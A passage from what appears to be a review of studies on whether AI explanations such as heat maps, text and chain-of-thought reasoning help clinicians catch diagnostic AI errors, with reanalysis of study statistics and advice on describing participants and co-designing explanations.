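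The results on agreement suggest that explanations made clinicians more compliant. In the 2024 experiment, explanations raised agreement with the AI from 77.1% to 79.5% (P = .009). When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, though this increase was not significant and the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about one point to a rise of 11. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 81%. If it was right on about 81% of the pictures, agreement with its correct predictions rose by only about 1.8 points:

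0.81 × 1.8 + 0.19 × 4.9 ≈ 2.4

There is no sign here that the explanations helped clinicians recognize the AI's errors.

The 25 dermatologists who took part in the eye-tracking study on site, using a dedicated device instead of a webcam, made 400 diagnoses in each condition. With explanations, they agreed with the AI 13 more times and were right about nine more times. Since there were only two possible answers, the AI must have been right in about 11 of the 13 extra agreements and wrong in two. That is 85% correct, almost the same as the AI's own balanced accuracy of 86.5%. The same pattern would appear if the dermatologists had just become slightly more willing to agree with any prediction. Their higher average is therefore not evidence that explanations improved their judgment, although 13 diagnoses are too few to rule out a real improvement.

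The eye movements fit the idea that clinicians check the AI against their own diagnosis. Dermatologists' eyes settled on more points when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed, both without explanations (an average of 19.6 versus 14.2) and with them (22.7 versus 16.7). A prediction that contradicts a dermatologist's first impression may prompt a closer look, or a closer look may lead to disagreement. On pictures that the AI got wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the conditions with and without explanations.

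Explanations had a larger effect on clinicians' confidence and trust. In the 2024 experiment, adding explanations to the AI's predictions raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by 18%, compared with predictions alone. The researchers consider this a benefit because clinicians are more likely to adopt a system they trust. But greater confidence without greater accuracy could be harmful if it makes a doctor less likely to order a biopsy or ask a colleague.

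The researchers could have tested this more directly. Clinicians could answer melanoma, a nevus to leave in place, or a nevus to cut out, but the accuracy measure treats both nevus answers as the same. A clinician who mistook a melanoma for a suspicious nevus and chose to cut it out was therefore marked wrong, although the patient would have had the cancer removed. A hospital would learn more from the number of melanomas that clinicians would have left in place, with and without explanations, than from the average accuracy.

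### Experiments with deliberate errors

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from being misled by a biased model. The researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases with chest X-rays of patients in acute respiratory failure and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from an ordinary model, and others came from one with a built-in bias, such as predicting pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps as explanations.

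Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. Heat maps therefore reduced the harm from the biased model by only about two points, which was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). Even a 7.2-point improvement would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

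This evidence is stronger than that from the melanoma studies because participants were randomly assigned to see the explanations or not. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that clinicians reject a prediction when its explanation makes no medical sense. In the X-ray experiment by Han and colleagues, doctors gave lower ratings to models with misplaced heat maps. But those doctors were evaluating a model, so judging its heat maps was part of their task. Clinicians diagnosing a patient may pay less attention to heat maps.

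Eye tracking supports this explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which physicians looked at heat maps no more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. A warning in the heat map is of little use if nothing prompts the doctor to examine it. In another experiment they describe, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical descriptions reduced over-reliance. The researchers designed those explanations by hand, so flaws in a method such as Grad-CAM can't have caused the result.

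*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of AI explanation on 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. One marked the important part of the patient's X-ray, and the other showed similar images from earlier cases. When the AI was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with marked regions and 85.3% with similar images. When the AI was wrong, they were correct only 23.6% of the time with marked regions and 26.1% with similar images.

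Physicians scored 7.5 points higher with marked regions than with similar images when the AI's prediction was correct, and 2.5 points lower when it was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, physicians would average higher with marked regions whenever the AI was right more than a quarter of the time. The experiment had no prediction-only arm, so it can't show whether either explanation was better than none. With either kind of explanation, physicians missed about three-quarters of the AI's errors, though some of those X-rays may have been hard enough to mislead them without an AI.

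### A strep throat AI that was always right

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how clinicians recognize strep throat from a smartphone photograph of the throat, which many would find difficult. The 121 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who saw patients remotely. Each judged four cases with the Modified Centor Score, a standard checklist for estimating the probability of strep from age and symptoms, and then four others with a mock-up of an AI.

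The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three displays. One gave figures for the AI's general performance, such as the share of infections it detects. Another used a bar chart to show how much redness, pus, swollen tonsils and the appearance of the tongue had contributed to the prediction. The third showed two throats with the predicted diagnosis and two with the opposite one. The performance figures did not explain the individual prediction, so the group that saw them is the closest the experiment has to a prediction-only arm.

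| Display | Strep cases detected | Healthy cases cleared | Agreement with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 10% | 75% | 42% |
| AI with performance figures | 62% | 77% | 69% |
| AI with feature chart | 60% | 65% | 63% |
| AI with similar cases | 62% | 90% | 76% |

The improvement over the Centor score is much less impressive than it looks. The AI displayed "positive" or "negative", while the score gave a probability, which was 11% to 17% even for the patients who had strep. A clinician who sees a 15% probability and predicts no strep is using the score sensibly, but this counted as a missed case if the patient had strep. Everyone also used the score first and the AI second, on different patients.

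Comparing the three AI displays avoids this problem. All the groups detected about the same share of infections. Clinicians shown similar cases cleared significantly more healthy patients than those shown the feature chart, but neither group differed significantly from clinicians shown the performance figures. The evidence that the two explanations differ is therefore stronger than the evidence that either one helps.

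The experiment could not measure over-reliance because every AI prediction was correct. A display that persuaded clinicians to accept anything would have had the best results. Under-reliance was common. Participants rejected between 24% and 37% of the AI's correct predictions, depending on the display.

Whether clinicians order a test also matters, because a remote diagnosis saves little if the patient has to come in anyway. Clinicians asked for a confirmatory test for 30% of the healthy patients when they used the Centor score, compared with 40% when the AI came with similar cases, 45% with performance figures and 51% with the feature chart. They may have followed an unfamiliar AI's diagnosis and then ordered a test because they did not quite believe it. Gomez and colleagues also found that clinicians trusted the AI less than the Centor score, significantly so with the performance figures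 and the feature chart. Yet they agreed with the AI much more often, so a trust questionnaire would have wrongly predicted which one they followed more.

### Text that misleads doctors

Two experiments on written explanations seem to contradict each other. In the first, the explanations made doctors more likely to accept wrong advice. In the second, radiologists did best when a language model explained its reasoning at length.

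In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions presented in random order: the AI's prediction alone, with a heat map, with a text explanation, or with both. The AI suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia, and participants rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was right 70% of the time. All four conditions used the same classifier, although participants believed they were using four different AI models.

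A model trained on radiologists' reports first predicted a finding and then wrote a sentence or so to explain it. Three radiologists rated how much of the information in each explanation was correct. An explanation could score well even if the prediction was wrong. For example, it might accurately describe cloudy patches in both lungs but attribute them to bleeding when the patient had pneumonia.

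Accuracy across all the X-rays did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants given text explanations were 6.2 points less accurate than those given heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those given both. Text did the most harm when it was mostly accurate but the AI's prediction was wrong. In those cases, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than participants given no explanation.

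The persuasiveness of text explanations helped when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. Participants with text were then 6.6 points more accurate than those with heat maps, because they were more willing to accept the advice despite the explanation. The gains and losses roughly canceled out, though text might have led to higher overall accuracy than heat maps if the AI had been more accurate.

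The clinicians preferred text explanations, rating them highest on all five qualities the researchers asked about, even though text misled them most. They also thought the AI was 17% less accurate with heat maps than with text, though it was equally accurate with both.

Adding a heat map to the text explanation removed much of the harm. Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants used the two together to judge whether the AI was right. For example, a doctor who reads about fluid at the base of the left lung can check whether the heat map marks that area. The combination worked best when explanations were good for correct predictions and poor for wrong ones. A hospital could not rely on this pattern, because it doesn't know in advance which explanations are good.

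### Text that seems to help radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist wrote a diagnosis for the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI, and the other three each saw a different kind of output from GPT-4. The standard output gave a diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The differential diagnosis listed five possible diseases in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. The chain-of-thought output explained step by step how the findings led to a single diagnosis.

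Physicians' accuracy was 5.0 points higher with the standard output than with no AI, and 2.5 points higher with the differential diagnosis, but neither difference was significant. With chain of thought, accuracy was 12.2 points higher than with no AI (P = .001), 7.2 points higher than with the standard output (P = .04), and 9.7 points higher than with the differential diagnosis (P = .004). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the AI's mistakes.

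The three groups did not receive the same predictions, however. Asking GPT-4 for a different kind of output also changed its answers.

| Output | AI's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15 of 20 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 13 of 20 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 16 of 20 | 91–94% | 30% |

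(The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also correct.)

The chain-of-thought group had one more correct prediction than the standard group. Each of the 20 cases can change accuracy by up to 5 points, so better predictions could account for much of that group's 7.2-point advantage. The differential diagnosis group had three fewer correct first answers than the chain-of-thought group, which could lower its accuracy by up to 15 points, more than the difference between those groups.

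Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. First, they ran a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. It still favored chain of thought, with odds of a correct answer about 1.7 times those with the standard output (P = .016). Second, they looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or wrong in all three. In these cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with chain of thought, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis and 89.6% with the standard output, and chain of thought had no significant advantage. They correctly point out that this analysis leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference. But the groups received different advice in those cases, so the effect of the reasoning can't be separated from the effect of the answer.

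The figures in the table also don't show that chain of thought helped radiologists catch errors. They followed wrong predictions about as often with chain of thought as with the standard output. Chain of thought looks safe only compared with the differential diagnosis, which led to far more over-reliance. It did better than the standard output because the AI made correct predictions more often and radiologists accepted them more readily.

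A better test would use the chain-of-thought output but hide the reasoning from a random half of the radiologists. Both groups would then see the same diagnoses, right and wrong, so any difference in their decisions would be due to the explanation.

The poor result for the differential diagnosis is surprising, because doctors learn to make such lists to avoid settling on one disease too early. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong, the correct diagnosis appeared lower on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete and discourages doctors from thinking of other diseases. The wrong answers in this group may also have been more plausible than those in the other groups, since they came from partly different cases.

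### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments' results conflict less than they first appear to. In both, some kind of text led clinicians to accept wrong predictions. The results differ on whether a detailed argument for one diagnosis has this effect, and there are several possible reasons for the difference.

The most convincing reason for the difference between the two studies' results is the kind of mistake the AI made. Kayser and colleagues chose X-rays with explanations of every quality, so participants saw some accurate descriptions attached to wrong predictions. Text explanations did the most harm in those cases. In the chain-of-thought group of Spitzer and colleagues, every wrong diagnosis came with an incorrect explanation, so radiologists never saw the combination that had misled people in the earlier experiment.

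The explanations also differed in length and structure. In the X-ray experiment, the model chose its answer and then wrote a brief statement in the style of a radiologist's report. The chain-of-thought explanations averaged 189 words and built up to an answer, so they gave radiologists more steps to check. But length alone doesn't make text safer, since the differential diagnoses were slightly longer and radiologists over-relied on them the most.

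The difference in tasks could also have contributed. Someone who only has to say whether pneumonia is present can accept the AI's suggestion without thinking of another disease. The radiologists had to write a diagnosis, which may have made them consider alternatives. They were also specialists, unlike the participants in the X-ray experiment, so they may have found flaws more easily.

The radiology experiment provided much less evidence than the X-ray experiment about how people respond to wrong predictions. The 23 radiologists in the chain-of-thought group saw four wrong predictions each, or 92 in total. In the X-ray experiment, 85 people each saw about six wrong predictions per condition, or roughly 510 per condition. A moderate increase in over-reliance among the radiologists could therefore have gone unnoticed.

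Researchers could test the first explanation by giving radiologists chain-of-thought arguments that describe the image correctly but reach the wrong diagnosis. If over-reliance rises, the radiologists in the 2026 experiment did well because GPT-4's mistakes were easy to see. This question may matter more with newer models, because if they describe images more accurately, a larger share of their remaining errors could come with accurate descriptions.

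### How far expertise protects clinicians

These results show that expertise does not always protect people from bad AI advice. Biased predictions lowered hospital clinicians' accuracy by 11 points, and radiologists followed most of the wrong first suggestions in a differential diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment with deliberate errors in which ten clinicians complied with the AI 86% of the time. The primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment appeared resilient, but that is not good evidence that clinicians in general are.

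Agreement with a wrong prediction can overstate the AI's influence, though. Dermatology clinicians in the 2024 melanoma experiment agreed with 63% of the wrong predictions before they saw explanations. But without any AI, they misdiagnosed about a third of all the moles, and probably more of the ones the classifier got wrong, so many would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy with a biased model is better evidence of influence, because it compares clinicians' performance with and without the model's advice.

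The experiments are consistent with a weaker claim, that clinicians' knowledge helps them reject some wrong advice. Radiologists rejected about 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw the standard or chain-of-thought output. But the experiments do not support the further claim that explanations help clinicians use that knowledge. No heat map that was tested against predictions alone clearly reduced over-reliance, and some text explanations increased it.

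This strengthens one argument for testing with clinicians. They can't be trusted to notice bad explanations, so it isn't enough for a developer to ask them whether an explanation was useful. Someone has to measure how often clinicians follow the AI's mistakes, with and without the explanation. Laypeople's results can't replace those measurements, which depend on which mistakes a clinician would otherwise have caught.

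But these experiments tested their explanations only on clinicians, so they cannot show that a crowd study would have led to a different choice. Most also found that explanations changed average accuracy very little, so a developer might reasonably ask why they should recruit clinicians to compare options that hardly differ.

The options can differ in their errors even when their average accuracy is the same, as they did for Kayser and colleagues. Small differences in average accuracy also take many participants to detect. Judging by the variation in the 2024 melanoma experiment, a study in which every clinician tries both conditions would need about 800 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of one point, and about 90 for a gain of three points. Most teams can't recruit 800 dermatologists, but they can include more cases in which the AI is wrong.

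Finding that an explanation adds nothing is also useful, because explanations take time to read. Participants in the X-ray experiment spent 36 seconds on each image with the prediction alone and 43 seconds with a text explanation as well. If a hospital learns that its radiologists do equally well without the text, removing it would save seven seconds per image and avoid the risk that someone accepts a wrong diagnosis because the explanation is fluent.

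## Differences among clinicians, and medical students as substitutes

Researchers who report that they tested an explanation "with clinicians" may have tested it on very different groups, who would not all notice the same flaws in an explanation of a chest X-ray. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), 59 of the 68 clinicians were nurses and nine were physicians. Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions Among Medical Students*, counted academics and medically trained administrators as clinicians alongside practicing doctors. The participants in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) included practicing clinicians, medical and nursing students, and public health researchers.

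### Radiologists and other physicians

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) compared 106 radiologists, the task experts, with 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The other physicians often read chest X-rays at work but have little formal training in it.

Participants diagnosed eight patients, each from a chest X-ray, a short history and written advice that listed findings and a diagnosis. For four of the patients, chosen at random, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. The researchers told about half the participants that the advice came from an AI and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist. In fact, a senior radiologist on the team had written all the advice and placed the arrows. The analysis covers six patients, because one had a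 normal X-ray with nothing to mark and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

Arrows raised the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 percentage points (P = .042) and that of the radiologists by 3.4 points (P = .12). Gaube and colleagues conclude that explanations mainly benefit physicians who are not task experts. But the gains differ by only 2.3 points, and the P value for that difference is about .5, based on standard errors estimated from the two P values above. Radiologists also had less room to improve, since they were right almost 95% of the time when they saw arrows and the advice was labeled as AI. On the hardest X-ray, the arrows also seemed to help radiologists considerably.

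The label on the advice may matter more than the participants' specialty. In the researchers' regression, arrows multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.3 when physicians believed the advice came from a human. When they believed it came from an AI, arrows multiplied the odds by only about 1.3 (2.30 × 0.57), which is not significant (P is roughly .3, estimated from the published figures). This difference in the arrows' effect could be due to chance (P = .14), but much of the evidence that arrows helped comes from physicians who thought a human had given the advice.

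Like the strep throat experiment, this one could not measure over-reliance, because all the advice was correct. Participants said whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis, and the researchers counted agreement as a correct answer. Gaube and colleagues used only correct advice because they wanted to test an ideal case in which advice should almost never fail. They also thought that, with only eight patients, wrong advice might make the advisor seem incompetent and lead participants to dismiss the advice more often. They expect these physicians would also have followed wrong advice, as physicians often did in an earlier study with the same X-rays.

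Emergency physicians often read X-rays at night or on weekends, when no radiologist is available, so they may benefit most from an AI's arrow that correctly marks an abnormality. They may also be less likely than a radiologist to notice a misplaced arrow. Swedish health professionals interviewed for *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage* (2025) likewise found an AI's suggested diagnoses more useful for less experienced colleagues, but thought it took extensive experience to avoid trusting the AI blindly.

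### A task without experts

A clinician can have the right profession for a task and still lack experience of it. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, a doctor training in obstetrics, to estimate how far a pregnancy had progressed. Sonographers normally do this by taking measurements, such as the circumference of the fetal head, and comparing them with a growth chart. In the experiment they had to judge by eye from a single ultrasound image, which nobody is trained to do. The researchers describe the participants as the people best qualified for the task, but not as experts in it, "because no experts exist".

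Each participant judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage. In the second they saw the AI's estimate, usually a range of about two weeks, and in the third they also saw its explanation. The explanation was a set of images from the AI's training data, with highlighted regions that the AI treated as similar to regions of the new image.

The AI's estimates reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days (P = .008). With explanations, the error fell further to 14.3 days, but this change was not significant (P = .6). The researchers used a test for two separate groups, although the same ten clinicians took part in both stages. A paired test on the ten individual changes gives a P value of about .35 and a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. Practice could also explain some of the improvement, because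 the explanations always came last.

Participants differed widely, which the average does not show. With explanations, six made smaller errors, by up to 7.1 days, and four made larger ones, by up to 4.6 days. The table shows five of the participants. Agreement means that the participant's estimate fell within the AI's range.

| Change in average error (days) | Agreement, prediction only | Agreement, explanation added | Participant's view of the explanations |
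|---|---|---|---|
| −7.1 | 49% | 98% | Showed where the AI was looking and increased trust |
| −7.1 | 29% | 37% | Showed where to look, but was sometimes "completely off" |
| −1.1 | 100% | 100% | Helped |
| +0.4 | 100% | 100% | Not particularly useful |
| +4.4 | 97% | 69% | Lost interest in the AI and stopped revealing its estimates |

The last participant had been following an accurate AI until its explanations discouraged them from doing so. No computed score of explanation quality would have predicted this. The participant in the first row went from agreeing with about half the AI's estimates to agreeing with nearly all of them. Because the AI's average error was only 9.4 days, this change would tend to reduce errors even if the participant learned nothing from the explanations about which estimates to trust.

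Some of the variation may have nothing to do with explanations. No one repeated the second stage without explanations, so we don't know how much a person's average error would have changed between sessions without them.

### When relying on the AI is appropriate

An estimate in days is rarely exactly right, so the researchers could not sort the AI's estimates into correct and incorrect ones. Nicolson and colleagues instead asked whether the AI was closer to the truth than the clinician had been alone. They used two conditions:

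- The clinician relied on the AI if |second estimate − AI's estimate| < |first estimate − AI's estimate|.
- The AI was better if |AI's estimate − true age| < |first estimate − true age|.

Reliance is appropriate when a clinician moves toward a better estimate or does not move toward a worse one. Not moving toward a better estimate is under-reliance, and moving toward a worse one is over-reliance.

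Suppose the true age is 200 days, a sonographer first estimates 170, and the AI estimates 190. The AI is off by 10 days and the sonographer by 30, so the sonographer should rely on the AI. Changing the estimate to 180 counts as appropriate reliance, while keeping it at 170 counts as under-reliance.

The definition is based on the clinician's behavior and ignores whether the final estimate improved, so it can count an improvement as over-reliance. If the true age is 200 days, and the sonographer first estimates 195 and the AI estimates 210, the sonographer is closer. Moving to 202 then counts as over-reliance, although it reduces the error from five days to two. Combining two estimates is often sensible when they might err in opposite directions, so researchers using this definition should also report the change in error.

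By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images with the AI's estimate alone and 69.2% with explanations, a nonsignificant difference (P = .3). With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. Like the dermatology physicians in Xu and colleagues' study, these clinicians lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, and on average they would have done better by copying the AI's estimate.

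### Predicting who will benefit

If age, role or experience predicted who benefits from an explanation, a hospital could show it only to those people. Nicolson and colleagues looked for such predictors and found none among the things they knew before the third stage, including age, clinical experience and opinions of AI. Improvement did correlate with whether participants said afterward that the explanations had helped (r = −0.74 with the change in error). But with ten participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so the study would have missed a moderate effect of experience.

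Larger studies have also found that years in practice are a poor predictor of how clinicians perform with advice. In the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.2 times as high for radiologists as for the other physicians, but years of experience made no significant difference (P = .27). These results are for accuracy with advice, not for how much the arrows helped. Nicolson and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues in which clinicians differed greatly in how they responded to an AI's predictions, and nothing, including experience, clearly predicted who would respond well.

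Experience may better predict how much clinicians rely on an AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde et al., 2025), 223 German dermatologists classified 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant and could revise each answer after seeing an AI's advice. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less. When the AI was right and a dermatologist's first answer was wrong, the dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When the AI was wrong and the first answer was right, the dermatologist kept that answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). Someone who relies on the AI even less will resist more of its errors but also reject more of its good advice. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct, not how the AI explained it, so their results can't show who would benefit from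 an explanation.

Surveys disagree on whether clinicians' views of AI vary with age or experience. In *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), 135 clinicians gave their views on AI systems that prescribe drugs, including when such a system should refer a case to a human. Their answers followed similar patterns whatever their experience, specialty or familiarity with AI. In *Towards HCXAI* (2026), Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez surveyed 41 health professionals, mostly in Navarre, Spain. The respondents trusted AI more for administrative work than for clinical decisions, regardless of their clinical or AI experience. By contrast, *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) found that older breast cancer clinicians considered an AI easier to understand than younger ones did (P = .014). That sample had only 28 people, five of them aged 25 to 35, and age was so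 closely tied to experience (r = 0.76) that their effects are hard to separate.

All three surveys recorded stated views or trust, which may not match what clinicians do. In the strep throat experiment by Gomez and colleagues, clinicians trusted the AI less than the standard checklist but agreed with the AI much more often. Two clinicians who give the same answer in a survey could therefore respond differently to a wrong diagnosis from an AI.

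Clinicians with similar careers can also disagree about which explanation is better. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four board-certified specialists, each with at least ten years of experience, compared 50 pairs of explanations. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.04 for the quality of the reasoning, 0.18 for how far a clinician could act on the explanation, and −0.06 for faithfulness to the model. One specialist called 45 of the 50 pairs ties for faithfulness and another never chose a tie, so part of the disagreement came from how readily they chose ties. If a developer had asked only one of the four which explanation to use, the answer would have depended largely on which specialist they asked.

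### What medical students and trainees can stand in for

Medical students are easier to recruit than specialists and know far more medicine than crowd workers, but they usually stand in for a tool's intended users. Residents, by contrast, are qualified doctors training in a specialty. They treat patients and are among the intended users of many diagnostic tools, so a study with residents can be application-grounded. Gaube and colleagues included residents in both groups, and their least experienced radiologist had worked for only six months.

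Medical students know clinical vocabulary, anatomy, and the textbook signs of common diseases, so they can reject an explanation that places pneumonia outside the lungs or lists a symptom the disease doesn't cause. But they have seen far fewer patients than practicing clinicians. They are less likely to know how irregular the border of a harmless mole can be, or to think of an uncommon disease that resembles the AI's diagnosis. They also have no established routine for the task and have never had to answer for a missed diagnosis.

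A student's knowledge of the task may matter more than whether they have qualified. For their experiment on text explanations, Kayser and colleagues recruited both students and doctors who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. They wanted participants who knew enough not to depend wholly on the AI but would still take its advice seriously, which makes sense for a tool meant for non-specialists. Conversely, a medical degree may help little when the task is unfamiliar. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute found that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's classification of fictitious patients.

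Few studies compare students and clinicians directly. In Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment, students appeared to defer to the AI more often than physicians, though the measure was unreliable. Moldt and colleagues surveyed 93 medical students and 65 clinicians in Germany. The groups had largely similar expectations of how AI would change medical practice, but students saw AI as a significantly greater threat to their professional identity, including their sense of their own expertise. A student who feels threatened might reject good advice for reasons that would matter less to an experienced doctor, though the survey did not test this.

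An explanation that doesn't mislead students may still mislead specialists, because students have fewer correct answers to lose. In an invented example, students who see only the AI's prediction reach the right diagnosis in 30% of the cases that the AI gets wrong, and specialists do so in 80%. Adding a persuasive explanation makes both groups miss half of the errors they would have caught, so the students' accuracy on these cases falls by 15 percentage points and the specialists' by 40. A study with students would greatly underestimate the harm to specialists. It could also overestimate the benefit when the AI is right, since students make more mistakes that a correct prediction can fix.

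Results from students carry over best when the question depends on knowledge that they share with the intended users. Most of the students Rago and colleagues tested couldn't tell what the numbers in a chart meant. A result like this gives the developer good reason to rewrite the chart before showing it to doctors. Before using students to study effects on diagnosis, researchers should check that students and clinicians perform similarly on the same cases without an explanation, especially on those the AI gets wrong. Even then, the two groups might differ in confidence or in how long they look at the explanation. If the tool is for teaching students, they are the intended users rather than substitutes.

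### Describing the participants

A study should report each participant group's specialty and role, and give separate results for groups that might respond differently. An average from 59 nurses and nine physicians mostly reflects the nurses' responses. Years in practice are worth reporting too, but they don't replace a description of participants' experience with the task. Seven of the ten clinicians in the ultrasound experiment scanned fetuses every day, yet none had been trained to estimate age by eye. Researchers should say how often participants do the task and whether they normally do it the way the study requires.

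Participants' experience with AI needs to be described in similar detail, because a clinician who uses AI every week may never have seen the kind of explanation being tested. About 65% of the clinicians in the breast cancer study had already used AI to help with diagnosis at work. None of the participants in the ultrasound experiment had used heat maps to analyze images, and the researchers suspect that this made the explanations harder to use.

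Readers also need to know how the researchers found participants and checked their credentials. Gaube and colleagues sent invitations to hospitals and residency programs, then asked participants to confirm their own specialty. Küper and colleagues recruited most of their dermatologists through the official email list of the German professional association, which makes impostors less likely, although anyone can forward a link. In the study with mostly nurses, a commercial panel supplied 113 people, 45 of whom were not included in the analysis. The provider did not disclose how many people it had rejected for fraud, or how many of the 45 were ineligible and how many had not finished. Even a verified sample may be unusual. Cadena-Yanez and colleagues warn that recruiting by email may have attracted professionals already interested in AI.

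Researchers could check names against a public register of licensed practitioners and store them separately from the answers, so that participants stay anonymous in the analysis. They should also report how well participants do the task without AI, because job titles and years of experience don't show how difficult participants find it. In the ultrasound experiment, the clinicians' average error without AI was 23.5 days.

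## Designing explanations together with clinicians

Clinicians can help design an explanation as well as test it. A developer might watch dermatologists at work, ask what they need to know about an AI's diagnosis, and show them sketches before writing any code. This takes clinicians' time, so it is worth doing only if the developer learns something that a test of the finished system would reveal too late or not at all.

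### What clinicians ask for

*What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to find out which explanations clinicians need. The researchers interviewed six intensive care and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, using imagined situations instead of a working system. The intensive care clinicians considered an alarm that predicted a cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The emergency clinicians considered a patient who looked well but whom a model had ranked as high risk.

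The clinicians wanted explanations mainly to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They asked which facts about the patient had led to the prediction, and those in intensive care wanted to see what had recently changed. They thought similar past patients could help with a diagnosis but would take too long to read about in an emergency. They also asked for a certainty score.

Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that an explanation should leave out information that wouldn't change what the clinician does. For example, it should not highlight the patient's age if the next step is the same at any age. This saves time, but it could hide that the model relies too heavily on age. An explanation that helps a clinician act quickly may therefore be a poor one for checking the model.

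Later studies showed clinicians actual explanations. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) used a system that predicts whether a COVID-19 patient needs to be in the hospital. The study compared SHAP with a Bayesian network, a model that displays its own probabilities, and with AraucanaXAI, which uses a small decision tree to imitate the system on cases like the patient's. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) used a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure to compare SHAP, counterfactuals and Anchors, which states a short rule such as "if these two blood values are above these limits, the risk is high". For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed intensive care staff about a tool that predicts when a patient will deteriorate.

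| Setting | Participants | What they saw | What they preferred or asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, Italy | 10 doctors | 10 patients each, three explanations per patient | SHAP, though some emergency doctors preferred the decision tree |
| Heart failure, Germany | 13 doctors, 2 nurses | One patient, three explanations | SHAP first, with more detail on demand and normal ranges for each value |
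| Intensive care, Australia | 7 doctors, 7 nurses | Two patients, two explanations each | Trends in vital signs, the patient's history, and short explanations they could skip |

Participants in the study by Haas and colleagues may have preferred SHAP more for its bar chart than for its method. They saw SHAP as a colored chart, the counterfactuals as a table of numbers and the Anchors rule as text. Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first, yet seven were unsure at some point what its values meant. One cardiologist said that pictures are quicker to take in than text or numbers during a working day. The counterfactuals might have ranked higher if they had also been shown as a chart.

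Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalyzed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on the AI's output, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. Developers who rely on their own idea of a good explanation may therefore answer questions that clinicians don't have.

### Clinicians who could not say what they needed

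Cerebral palsy is a group of movement disorders caused by damage to the developing brain. Babies who had complications before or during birth may go through years of screening for it, although nine in ten of those screened in Norway do not have it. Specially trained clinicians look for signs in how a baby moves, and usually can't make a confident diagnosis until the child is one or two years old. A hospital and a university in Trondheim used 557 videos to develop a model that estimates a baby's risk from three minutes of video.

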